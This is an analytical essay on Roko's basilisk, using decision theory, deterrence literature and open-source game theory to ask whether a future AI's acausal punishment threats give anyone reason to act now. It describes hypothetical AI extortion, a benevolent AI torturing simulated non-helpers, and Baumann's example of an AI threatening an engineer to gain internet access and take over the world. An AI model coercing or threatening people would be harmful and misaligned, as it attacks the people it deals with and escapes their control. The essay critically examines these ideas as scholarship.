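# Roko's Basilisk: Do Threats from a Hypothetical Future Agent Give Reasons to Act Now?

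## Roko's 2010 argument and the ideas it uses

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful artificial intelligence that does not yet exist. The imagined AI is benevolent in most respects, but it punishes people who knew it was possible and did not help to create it. The punishment is meant to influence those people beforehand, since they may work harder to bring the AI about if they expect to be punished. A user called Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptical website RationalWiki, a commenter likened the idea to the "basilisk" in a story by David Langford, an image that kills whoever looks at it, and another user coined the full phrase in early 2011.

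The philosophical question is whether a threat from a hypothetical future agent can give a person living now any reason to act. In the best-known version of the argument, the threat gives that person a reason to help build the agent. Roko used the argument to oppose building an AI of that kind.

### Threats and incentives

A threat is a plan to harm someone unless they comply with a demand. The harm is a negative incentive, while a benefit for complying, such as a fee, is a positive one. Carrying out a threat is usually bad for the threatener too. For example, a racketeer might threaten to break a shopkeeper's windows unless he pays. If the shopkeeper refuses, breaking the windows takes a night's work, risks arrest and cannot undo the refusal. The shopkeeper therefore has to judge whether the threat is credible, meaning that he has good reason to think the racketeer would carry it out. Racketeers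 can make their threats credible by building a reputation or by precommitment, which means binding themselves in advance to do something they may have no reason to do when the time comes.

A future agent cannot send a message or exert physical influence back to 2010. Its threat would have to be acausal, meaning that it would work, if at all, only through each side's reasoning about the other. Whether reasoning alone can make a threat work depends on a disputed question in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Two puzzles show what is in dispute.

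### Newcomb's problem and the copy dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older puzzle in 1960. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday, a predictor that is almost always right put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both.

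Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The player's choice today cannot change what the predictor put in the opaque box yesterday, so a follower of CDT uses the same probability that the million is there when evaluating both acts. If that probability is 1%, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more at any other probability too. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would also advise taking both, whatever it contained.

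Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the opaque box is very good news, because the predictor probably foresaw it and left the million. Even if the predictor is right only 80% of the time, taking the opaque box alone has an expected value of 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, compared with 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000 for taking both. With these payoffs, a follower of EDT takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

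The logical decision theories include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An agent that follows one of them chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. A good predictor has in effect already run the player's procedure. If the procedure's output is "take one box", the predictor forecast that yesterday, and the player gets the million.

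Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that once the predictor has filled the boxes or left them empty, taking both yields $1,000 more. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, while most of the others answered "other".

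The second puzzle is closer to Roko's case, because it has two agents in it. In a prisoner's dilemma each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs, in dollars, might be these, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Defect | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player is an exact copy of the first, in an identical room with identical information, the two will make the same choice, so the $15 and $0 outcomes cannot occur. An agent that follows CDT still defects. If it assigns probability p to the copy cooperating, its expected payoff is 10p from cooperating and 15p + (1 − p) from defecting, which is larger for every value of p. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1. An agent that follows EDT treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence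 that the copy will cooperate, so it compares $10 with $1 and cooperates. An agent that follows a logical decision theory also cooperates, because it regards itself as choosing a single output for both rooms.

The result depends on how close the match is. If the other player is only similar and makes the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff under EDT is 10r for cooperating and 15 − 14r for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperation only if r is above 0.625. Below that, the connection between the players is too weak, and EDT recommends defection, as CDT does. One of the main disputes about Roko's argument is whether a person living now could have anything like this connection with a machine that nobody has built.

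EDT and the logical theories sometimes disagree. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the player sees the million. Taking one box no longer gives any evidence about the money, so a follower of EDT takes both. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, instead considers which policy would have been best to have from the start. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. The best policy here is to take one box even when the million is visible, because the predictor rewards players who have that policy. An agent that decides by policy can therefore do things that look pointless at the time, such as punishing people for a choice they made decades earlier.

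Roko used timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed but not finished. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page account puts off the formal statement of the algorithm, so Roko was arguing from a sketch of how an agent using the theory would reason.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Roko also drew on Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that a powerful AI should carry out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. CEV is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him.

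In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. His real reason is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. "Coherent" means that the AI acts on wishes that many people's extrapolated selves share and few strongly oppose. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something.

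Yudkowsky later called the proposal obsolete, but LessWrong users were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for a benevolent AI. Roko's argument was disturbing because it was about an AI with this goal, which was supposed to be the good outcome, and not about a machine that hates people or has the wrong goal by accident.

### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Many of them supported the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to see a benevolent AI built before a dangerous one. On 22 July he posted "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about the strain on donors who felt they should give everything to the cause and were neglecting the people they loved. Some had partners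 who threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which proposed a way to relieve this strain. Yudkowsky deleted the second post within hours, but its text survives. The anthropologist Beth Singler cites a copy on RationalWiki in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, and RationalWiki's main article on the subject quotes the central passage.

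In that passage Roko supposes that AI advances rapidly to superhuman ability, that the result is good for humanity, and that a single AI then holds decisive power and pursues CEV. Such an agent would have wanted to exist sooner because, as RationalWiki's editors explain, more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them. It cannot act on the past, but it might have precommitted to punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who foresaw this would give more, which would make the good outcome more likely. Roko thought the punishment would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences.

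Oddly, people who had never worried about existential risk would enjoy the new world, while many of those who had tried to help would suffer in it. Roko suggested, for example, that these could be the least generous half of those who had helped. A donor who gave half their salary could be worse off than a neighbour who gave nothing and had never heard of the problem.

The threat is meant to change what people do, and it could only influence someone who had thought of the agent. Punishing anyone else would be useless, even as a policy. Roko also wondered whether the agent would single out people who had considered this very argument, because they had the best chance of reproducing the agent's reasoning in their heads. On this view, reading the post made someone a better target.

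A simplified case shows how the step is supposed to work. Alice lives now and has the complete source code of Bob, a program that will run after her death. She reads in the code that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. Bob has sent her nothing, but she knows what he will do. If Bob followed CDT, Alice would find no such rule in the code, because a CDT agent would see no use in rewarding or punishing a decision already made. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat his own decision and Alice's forecast of it as the same output, much as the two copies do in the prisoner's dilemma. The connection that allows copies to cooperate at a distance then seems to allow one agent to extort money from another. The example gives Alice the exact code and certainty that Bob will exist, neither of which a LessWrong reader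 had in 2010.

Some targets would die before the agent arrived, so in Roko's scheme the agent would simulate them in software, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation. Targets would fear this punishment as their own only if they regarded a simulation as themselves, a view that Yudkowsky held and many readers do not share. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* concludes that the whole premise becomes meaningless without this view. That conclusion is too strong, because a target who is still alive when the agent appears can fear it without any theory about copies, and a person can also dread the torture of a simulated stranger.

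Roko thought that responding to the threat by giving more would make matters worse, because a donor who reasons that way shows that the threat works and gives the agent even more reason to aim it at them. His post instead proposed buying a lottery ticket and precommitting to give all the winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky accepted, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the donor would win and make an enormous donation in at least one branch. Roko thought this would satisfy the agent. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

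### Five premises

Without the lottery and the quantum branches, the argument that a target has to judge comes down to five premises:

1. A future agent of this kind will exist.
2. The agent gains if people who lived before it expected it to punish non-helpers, the people who knew that it was possible and did not help to create it.
3. Once it exists, the agent would carry the punishment out.
4. The target can foresee all this well enough for the threat to reach them.
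5. The target should respond to the threat by doing what the agent would want.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. The agent benefits from people's expectation of punishment, which they either had or lacked before the agent existed. The punishment itself comes afterwards and uses resources. An agent could therefore gain a great deal from being feared and still have no reason to hurt anyone, just as a racketeer can profit from a shopkeeper's fear without breaking a window. To argue that the agent would still punish people, Roko relied on precommitment and on an agent that does not follow CDT. A reader who thinks that CDT is the right theory, and that a powerful AI would follow it, can reject premise 3.

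Premise 4 requires more than having heard of the idea. In the copy dilemma, the players are connected because they run the same procedure. A target who has only a rough picture of some frightening machine is not tracking its decision, because the picture would be the same even if the machine spared everyone.

Premise 5 is about what the target ought to do, while the other four are about what is or will be true. It also affects premise 2, because if targets generally ignore threats of this sort, expecting punishment does not lead them to help, and the agent gains nothing from their expecting it. The agent therefore has a motive to make such threats only if some people will give in to them.

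The argument needs all five to hold. A reader who gave each of the first four a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a chance of about 6%. Some months after making the argument, Roko put the probability of the danger he had in mind at something like 1 in 500. Someone who fears an extreme punishment may still think that is too high to ignore, which is why many commentators compare the argument with Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the stakes are infinite.

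### One conditional, two conclusions

The first four premises support the conditional claim that if people build this agent, it will punish non-helpers. This claim does not by itself imply anything about what to do. Someone who assumes the agent will be built will conclude that it is prudent to help. Someone who finds the punishment intolerable and thinks people can still choose what to build will conclude that people should not build the agent. Others may accept the conditional and draw neither conclusion, for instance because they think the agent will never exist.

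Which of the two practical conclusions a reasoner draws depends on how much control they have over premise 1. A single donor can do little about whether the agent arrives, and so may ask only how to appease it. The designers, or a community that pays for their work, can ask whether to make premise 1 false. Roko addressed both groups. His advice to individuals was the lottery ticket, a cheap way of complying. He gave his conclusion about design in the comments, after a commenter named Gerard remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring an angry mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than bring in more money. Roko agreed that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace CEV as the goal for its AI with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". X-risk reducers are people who work or give money to reduce existential risks.

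Roko, then an intern at the institute, opposed a particular design, an agent that pursued CEV and was willing to use acausal threats. He was not calling for an end to work on benevolent AI. Yudkowsky disputed that a CEV agent would ever make such threats. Neither man told readers to help build a punishing agent.

The public nevertheless came to know the argument as a call to help the AI. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents Roko's question as a dilemma for people who are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming, in which helping it guarantees their obsolescence and not helping may bring eternal punishment. This version treats premise 1 as certain, which removes the option of not building the agent, and omits that the agent was supposed to be benevolent. Business Insider concluded that people had better help the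 robots. The website Outer Places attributed to Roko the claim that everyone should be working to appease an omnipotent AI.

Much of this goes back to how LessWrong handled the affair. Yudkowsky banned the topic from the site for about five years, so the people who had read the post could not easily explain it. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about the idea to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong, having inferred from Yudkowsky's angry comments that the site's users believed the argument. The passage grew into a separate article. Its editors found Roko's reasoning hard to follow and took it for a defence of Yudkowsky's programme. For several years their article was the main account journalists could find, and the claim looked better supported as other sites repeated it. RationalWiki's article still opens with the comparison to Pascal's wager and presents the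 basilisk as an argument that people should support such ideas financially, although further down its editors report that Roko wrote partly to expose a flaw in CEV.

A reader who saw only the central passage of Roko's post could reasonably mistake it for a fundraising appeal with a threat attached. The post was full of the site's jargon, addressed donors, mentioned giving 100% of one's disposable income, and proposed a lottery scheme as a way to pay what the agent would demand. Claiming that somebody used the argument to raise money is a much more serious charge than claiming that someone posted a bad argument on a blog, and it needs evidence. The accounts that describe the argument as a tool for soliciting donations don't name anyone who used it that way.

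## Would the agent carry out its threat once it existed?

Premise 3 of Roko's argument is that the agent, once it exists, would carry out the punishment. But by then, the people it wanted to influence have already helped or failed to help. A small game with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for the premise and what would have to change for the threat to be credible.

### A two-step game

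The target moves first and chooses whether to help create the agent. Helping lowers the target's payoff by 10 and raises the agent's by 50, for example because the agent then arrives some years sooner. The agent comes into existence either way, learns what the target did, and either punishes the target or does nothing. Punishing lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the target's by 100. The table gives the target's payoff first.

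| | Agent does nothing | Agent punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Target helps | −10, 50 | −110, 49 |
| Target does not help | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |

We can solve a game like this by starting with the last move. If the target refused to help, the agent gets 0 from doing nothing and −1 from punishing, so it does nothing. If the target helped, the agent gets 50 from doing nothing and 49 from punishing, so it again does nothing. A target who works this out expects no punishment either way. Helping would then get the target −10 and refusing would get 0, so the target refuses.

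Another outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In this outcome, the agent plans to punish a refusal and the target, expecting this, helps. The target has no reason to switch, since refusing would bring −100 instead of −10. The agent has no reason to drop its plan, because it never has to carry it out. But this equilibrium depends on a plan that the agent would abandon if the target refused. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, now known as subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach. The plan to punish fails this test, and the only outcome that passes is the one with no help and no punishment.

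A binding commitment made early enough would reverse the result. If the agent could commit in advance, where the target could see it, to punishing a refusal and nothing else, the target would have to choose between −10 and −100, and would help. The agent would gain 50 and never lose the 1 from carrying out the punishment. The target would not need to be certain of punishment, because helping is the better choice whenever a refusal brings more than a 10% chance of punishment and helping brings none. If the punishment were a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 100, any chance above 1 in 100,000 would be enough, so showing that the agent probably wouldn't punish anyone does not completely remove the threat.

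The future agent cannot commit to its threat before the target decides whether to help, because it does not exist yet. Roko wrote that it might have "precommitted", but it could do that only once it existed, and committing then to punish past refusals would be as useless as the punishment. Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2014 Reddit thread, which the Alignment Forum's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes at length. He wrote that an agent that followed through would spend resources "at no gain to itself", since nothing it does later can cause people to have helped earlier.

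### When extortion works

Ordinary extortionists also lose something and gain nothing by carrying out a threat after a refusal, yet victims sometimes pay them. Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, discusses when this is possible in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. In his example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice threatens to press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann gives three rough conditions on the payoffs and argues that extortion works well only if all of them hold to a sufficient degree. The table applies them to his example and to the two-step game.

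| Condition | Alice and Bob | Two-step game |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener can gain a lot compared with what it can lose | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | 50 / 1 = 50 |
| By refusing, the target can gain little compared with what it can lose | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | 10 / 90 = 0.11 |
| The threat hurts the target much more than the threatener | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | 100 / 1 = 100 |

In the second row, Bob saves $1,000 by refusing if Alice backs down, but if she carries out her threat, he loses $9,000 more than he would have paid.

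On these numbers the future agent is in a better position than Alice. It also has less to fear from retaliation, because a target who is dead or powerless by the time the agent arrives cannot retaliate. Baumann illustrates the effect of retaliation by giving Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it when Alice presses hers, her first ratio falls from 2 to 0.4 and her third from 20 to 4.4.

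The agent has no way to show that it is committed to its threat. Baumann points out that showing commitment may be quite difficult when a threatener can do the harm only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. Alice could sign a contract that forfeits her savings if she fails to press the button, and let Bob read it. A racketeer can break one window today to show that he is willing to break the rest. A future agent cannot carry out a small part of its threat beforehand, and the target cannot watch it commit itself. People living now can assert that the agent will punish non-helpers, but they could say so just as easily if it were false.

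One of Baumann's examples is fairly close to Roko's. An AI that needs internet access to take over the world tells an engineer that it will kill him if he refuses to connect it and it succeeds some other way. Even though this AI can talk to the engineer, Baumann thinks it unclear whether it could commit itself credibly, since it would have no reason to harm him after taking over. He still suspects that a superintelligent AI could get most people to give in if they had not prepared, partly because it might find unforeseen ways to persuade them. Roko's agent cannot try to persuade anyone until it exists.

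### Reputation, revenge and the makers

A threatener may have reasons to punish that don't depend on changing the past. The most familiar is reputation. In the two-step game, the agent would punish a refusal if doing so improved its payoff from later dealings with others by more than 1. This threshold is low because punishing takes a powerful agent little effort.

Even so, the agent would need later parties whom it wants to influence, and they would have to learn of the punishment and take it as evidence of how it will treat them. In Roko's scenario a single AI holds decisive power, so it has little need to frighten people into obeying. It also could not repeat its original demand that people help create it, because it would already exist. If it expected to meet other powerful agents, a reputation for cruelty might do it more harm than good. Baumann notes that carrying out a threat makes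 later threats more believable, but it also marks the threatener as uncooperative and can discourage others from trading with it. He expects the overall effect to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he thinks this is far from clear.

The agent might also want to punish people for its own sake. If hurting a non-helper were worth more than 1 to it, it would do so without considering incentives. People sometimes have this desire, and it can make their threats believable. The economist Thomas Schelling remarks in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking that this was the right policy. An attacker who expects a people to fight whatever the consequences has good reason to stay away.

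To use this in Roko's argument, someone would have to explain where the agent's desire to punish comes from and how a target could know about it decades ahead. Roko's agent pursues what people would want on reflection, and according to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. An AI with badly chosen goals might enjoy punishing people, but it is hard to see why it would single out those who didn't help create it, since it could equally well resent the people who built it.

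Unlike the agent, its makers live at the same time as the target and could commit themselves before the target chooses. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) describes how a defender whose threats nobody believes can hand control of the punishment to someone known to be eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Developers could likewise program an AI to punish non-helpers and publish its code.

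The makers would need to convince the target that they were likely to succeed in building the AI, and that the rule to carry out the threat would survive in a system much more capable than they are. They also face the same problem as the agent at the last step. By the day before they switch the AI on, the threat has had whatever effect it can have, and they lose nothing by deleting the rule. They would therefore have to commit themselves, as well as the AI, to keeping it. If they managed all this, the result would be an ordinary threat, communicated by living people, that the police could deal with, whereas Roko's threat was supposed to work without anyone making it.

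### The deterrence debate

Philosophers and strategists argued about such threats for decades before Roko's post, in connection with nuclear war. A country threatens to retaliate in order to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills millions of people and prevents nothing. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described adversaries as each acting "with a view to the expectations that he creates", and a country that wants others to expect retaliation has to worry about whether it would really retaliate. In *The Art of Commitment*, he notes that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down".

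The political scientist Frank Zagare argues in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that one standard account of nuclear peace rests on two incompatible assumptions. It assumes that states are rational when an opponent's threat deters them, but irrational when they themselves threaten mutual destruction. Roko's argument similarly seems to assume a target who responds to incentives and an agent that accepts a loss for no gain. Philosophers debated whether a single standard of rationality could cover both making such a threat and carrying it out.

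Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. He argues that it can be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it, because the intention can prevent the attack, and if it does, nobody retaliates. But he also argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention. Such an agent knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate if the attack came, and it cannot sincerely intend to do what it sees conclusive reasons against doing. It would first have to corrupt itself, for instance through a re-education programme that left it vengeful.

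This is a problem for Roko's remark that the punishment would be "oh-so-very utilitarian". Once the agent exists, torturing non-helpers only adds suffering. On Kavka's argument, a rational utilitarian could not intend to do it, however useful the intention might have been. The agent would have had to corrupt itself before its targets made their choices, but it did not exist then. Kavka's case for forming the intention also covers only threats that are very likely to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. Keeping some of one's disposable income is hardly such an offence, and a threat that most potential donors have never heard of is unlikely to prevent it.

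David Gauthier took the opposite view in 1984, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is rational to act on it when deterrence fails. Dworkin likewise argued in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that someone who makes a legitimate threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. David Lewis disagreed with Gauthier in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, and that the first can be right while the second is wrong, even if the first causes the second. He added that if a person implants in himself a desire to retaliate, retaliating would satisfy that desire but would not serve his desires as a whole.

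Another of Kavka's inventions, the toxin puzzle, isolates the disagreement. A rich man will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. He is very good at detecting insincerity. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning you either have the money or you don't, and drinking won't change that. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention and get the million.

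Gauthier (1994) replies in *Assure and Threaten* that you should drink the toxin. People whose way of deliberating lets them form and keep such intentions end up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. On Gauthier's theory, as Parfit (2001) summarises it, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is beneficial to have. An agent that reasoned like this might seem likely to carry out Roko's threat.

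In the same paper, however, Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence. The person who drinks the toxin still comes out ahead, but someone who carries out a failed threat does not. He imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane, one of whom wants to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the whole lane go to ruin if he does. If the first farmer stops anyway and the second carries out the threat, the second is left without a usable lane. He would have been better off maintaining it alone, as he would have done had he never made the threat. He has also learned from the refusal that making the threat was a mistake, however sensible it seemed at the time. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person who sees this cannot sincerely make the threat.

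He makes an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against competitors who cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy, and in that case retaliating is rational. The exception does not cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat even once would do the threatener more harm than the policy could ever do good. He adds that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, since the sensible response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting.

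The exception doesn't extend to Roko's agent, even though punishing people would lower its payoff so little that, in the two-step game, the gain from one helper would outweigh the loss from punishing 50 people. Gauthier argues that the firm should act consistently with a commitment it actually made, and the firm adopted its policy before its competitors cut their prices. The future agent had made no commitments when its targets were deciding. It would punish them only if it honoured commitments it never made, on the grounds that they would have been good ones to make.

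### An agent that judges policies

An agent that follows updateless decision theory would honour such commitments, because it keeps to the policy that was best from the start. Suppose that targets correctly foresee the agent's policy. A proportion p of them help if the agent will punish non-helpers, and none help if it will spare everyone. If the agent gains 50 from each helper and loses 1 for each punishment, punishing non-helpers gives it an average of 50p − (1 − p) per target, while sparing everyone gives it 0. Punishing is therefore better if p is greater than 1/51, or about 2%. The agent does not need to bind itself in advance, because it treats the targets' forecast and its own policy as a single output.

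Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that his first objection was open to this kind of reply. In the passage that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, he notes that many people deny that rational agents always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He says most of their arguments also count implicitly against the claim that the future agent would have no incentive to punish. A reader who thinks it rational to cooperate with an exact copy therefore needs a better objection to Roko than that the punishment comes too late.

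An updateless agent would not necessarily choose to punish. Baumann suggests that such an agent might decide never to extort anyone, even when it could profit from doing so. Before it knew what position it would be in, it was as likely to be extorted as to extort. If other agents reason similarly enough that its decision is closely linked to theirs, a policy of never extorting could leave it better off. How much this would restrain an agent with no serious rivals depends on whether it reasons as if it did not yet know its position, or only from the position it is in.

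Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the agent is willing to use threats. The agent would much prefer people to believe the threat without using resources to carry it out. If a proportion p of targets believe the threat and help, an agent that is bluffing gets 50p on average, while one that really punishes gets 50p − (1 − p). Bluffing is better unless every target helps, in which case there is nobody to punish and the two are equal. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, believing that both will cooperate. In Roko's case, defecting means leaving the non-helpers alone.

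The punishing policy can do better than the bluff only if targets can tell which of the two the agent is following, which would require very detailed knowledge of how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky thinks that two AIs with strong knowledge of each other might manage this when both are trying hard to cooperate, but he doubts that a human could. He also asks why anyone would try, since success would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat.

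## Can a person and a future agent know each other well enough?

The case of Alice and Bob is the most favourable one for a threat from the future, because Alice has Bob's complete source code and is certain that he will one day run. His future conduct can influence her without anything travelling into the past, because the code she reads today also determines what he will do decades later. If the code makes Bob punish people who left him nothing, Alice will find that rule and may decide to pay, but if it makes him spare everyone, she will keep her money.

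Bob gains from being a punisher only if Alice's act depends on his real policy, so that she would have acted differently if he had been going to spare her. His policy also has to depend on how she would respond to it. A Bob who punished misers out of spite, regardless of the effect on them, might well frighten Alice, but Roko's argument gives no reason to expect a Bob like that. In the argument, Bob punishes only because the prospect of punishment is supposed to get people to help.

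### When punishing pays

Let h1 be the chance that a target helps if the agent is a punisher, and h0 the chance that the target helps if it is not. The agent gains G from help and loses c by punishing someone who refused. A punisher's average payoff per target is h1 × G − (1 − h1) × c, and the payoff of an agent that spares everyone is h0 × G. Punishing is therefore the better policy only if

(h1 − h0) × G > (1 − h1) × c.

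In the two-step game, G is 50 and c is 1. If h0 is zero, the condition gives the earlier threshold of about 2% for targets who, like Alice, correctly foresee the agent's policy.

Someone who has read a forum post about a punishing AI might be frightened enough to have a 30% chance of donating. This person's picture of the agent isn't based on the real agent, so the chance is 30% whether the agent will torture non-helpers or never hurt anyone. This means h1 equals h0, so the left side of the condition is zero and the agent cannot gain by punishing. The table compares this person with two others.

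| Target | h1 | h0 | Payoff from punishing | Payoff from sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the code and sometimes gives in | 0.30 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Imagines a punisher | 0.30 | 0.30 | 14.3 | 15 |
| Has a faint clue to the real policy | 0.31 | 0.29 | 14.81 | 14.5 |

The last row shows a limit of the objection. Punishing takes so few resources here that a difference of two percentage points is enough to make it worthwhile. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people frightened by the idea, asked why the agent would need its target to know it well. The commenter thought torture might be worth the resources if it made cooperation even slightly more probable.

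The arithmetic partly supports the commenter. Suppose a target guesses whether the agent is a punisher, is right with probability q in either case, and helps only if they guess that it is. Then h1 is q and h0 is 1 − q, and punishing is worthwhile for the agent if q is above 51/101, or about 50.5%, which is barely better than chance.

But the guess has to vary with the agent's real policy. A person who expects every future AI to be a punisher will be right if a punisher arrives, but h1 still equals h0. General knowledge about AI has the same limitation. Someone who follows the field might guess the aims of future systems better than chance, but the facts behind that guess are the same whether the agent punishes people or spares them, so they give the agent no reason to prefer either policy. In the commenter's scenario, the person's belief in torture makes cooperation more probable, and the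 agent benefits from that belief without torturing anyone.

### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory gives a formal account of what it would mean for two agents to know each other well enough. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each program receives the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would do better by changing only their own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) notes that reading an opponent's code allows credible commitments that are impossible in an ordinary game.

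The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get $10 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets $1 at most, because CliqueBot defects, so neither player has a reason to switch. But the arrangement is brittle because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a program of this kind will defect against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in its code.

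A more flexible program might simulate its opponent to predict what the opponent will do. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. A formal system can prove from their code that B is true if A is provable, and that A is true if B is provable. It can therefore prove that "A and B" is true if "A and B" is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. "A and B" is therefore provable, so both programs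 find a proof and cooperate.

According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), most computer science graduate students predict defection when they consider a similar program that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, even after a few minutes of discussion. In fact, the programs cooperate if the limit is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked results of this kind with the proof-verification software Lean (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

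FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so long as the formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. But it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it $15 instead of $10. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, defects in that case. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

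PrudentBot thus cooperates only with a partner whose own cooperation is conditional. Someone who helps because of an imagined punisher is more like the program that cooperates with everyone. Yudkowsky compares the threat to a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent defects by not punishing people who didn't help. An agent that reasoned like PrudentBot would accept this person's help and not carry out the punishment.

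Duclaux and colleagues also study cases between full knowledge and none. Each of their programs receives a belief about its opponent, which is a set of probabilities over the programs the opponent might have submitted. If a player's program gets the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the player is in effect choosing an act in the ordinary game. When neither program gets any information about the other, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. This corresponds formally to a target for whom h1 equals h0. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation.

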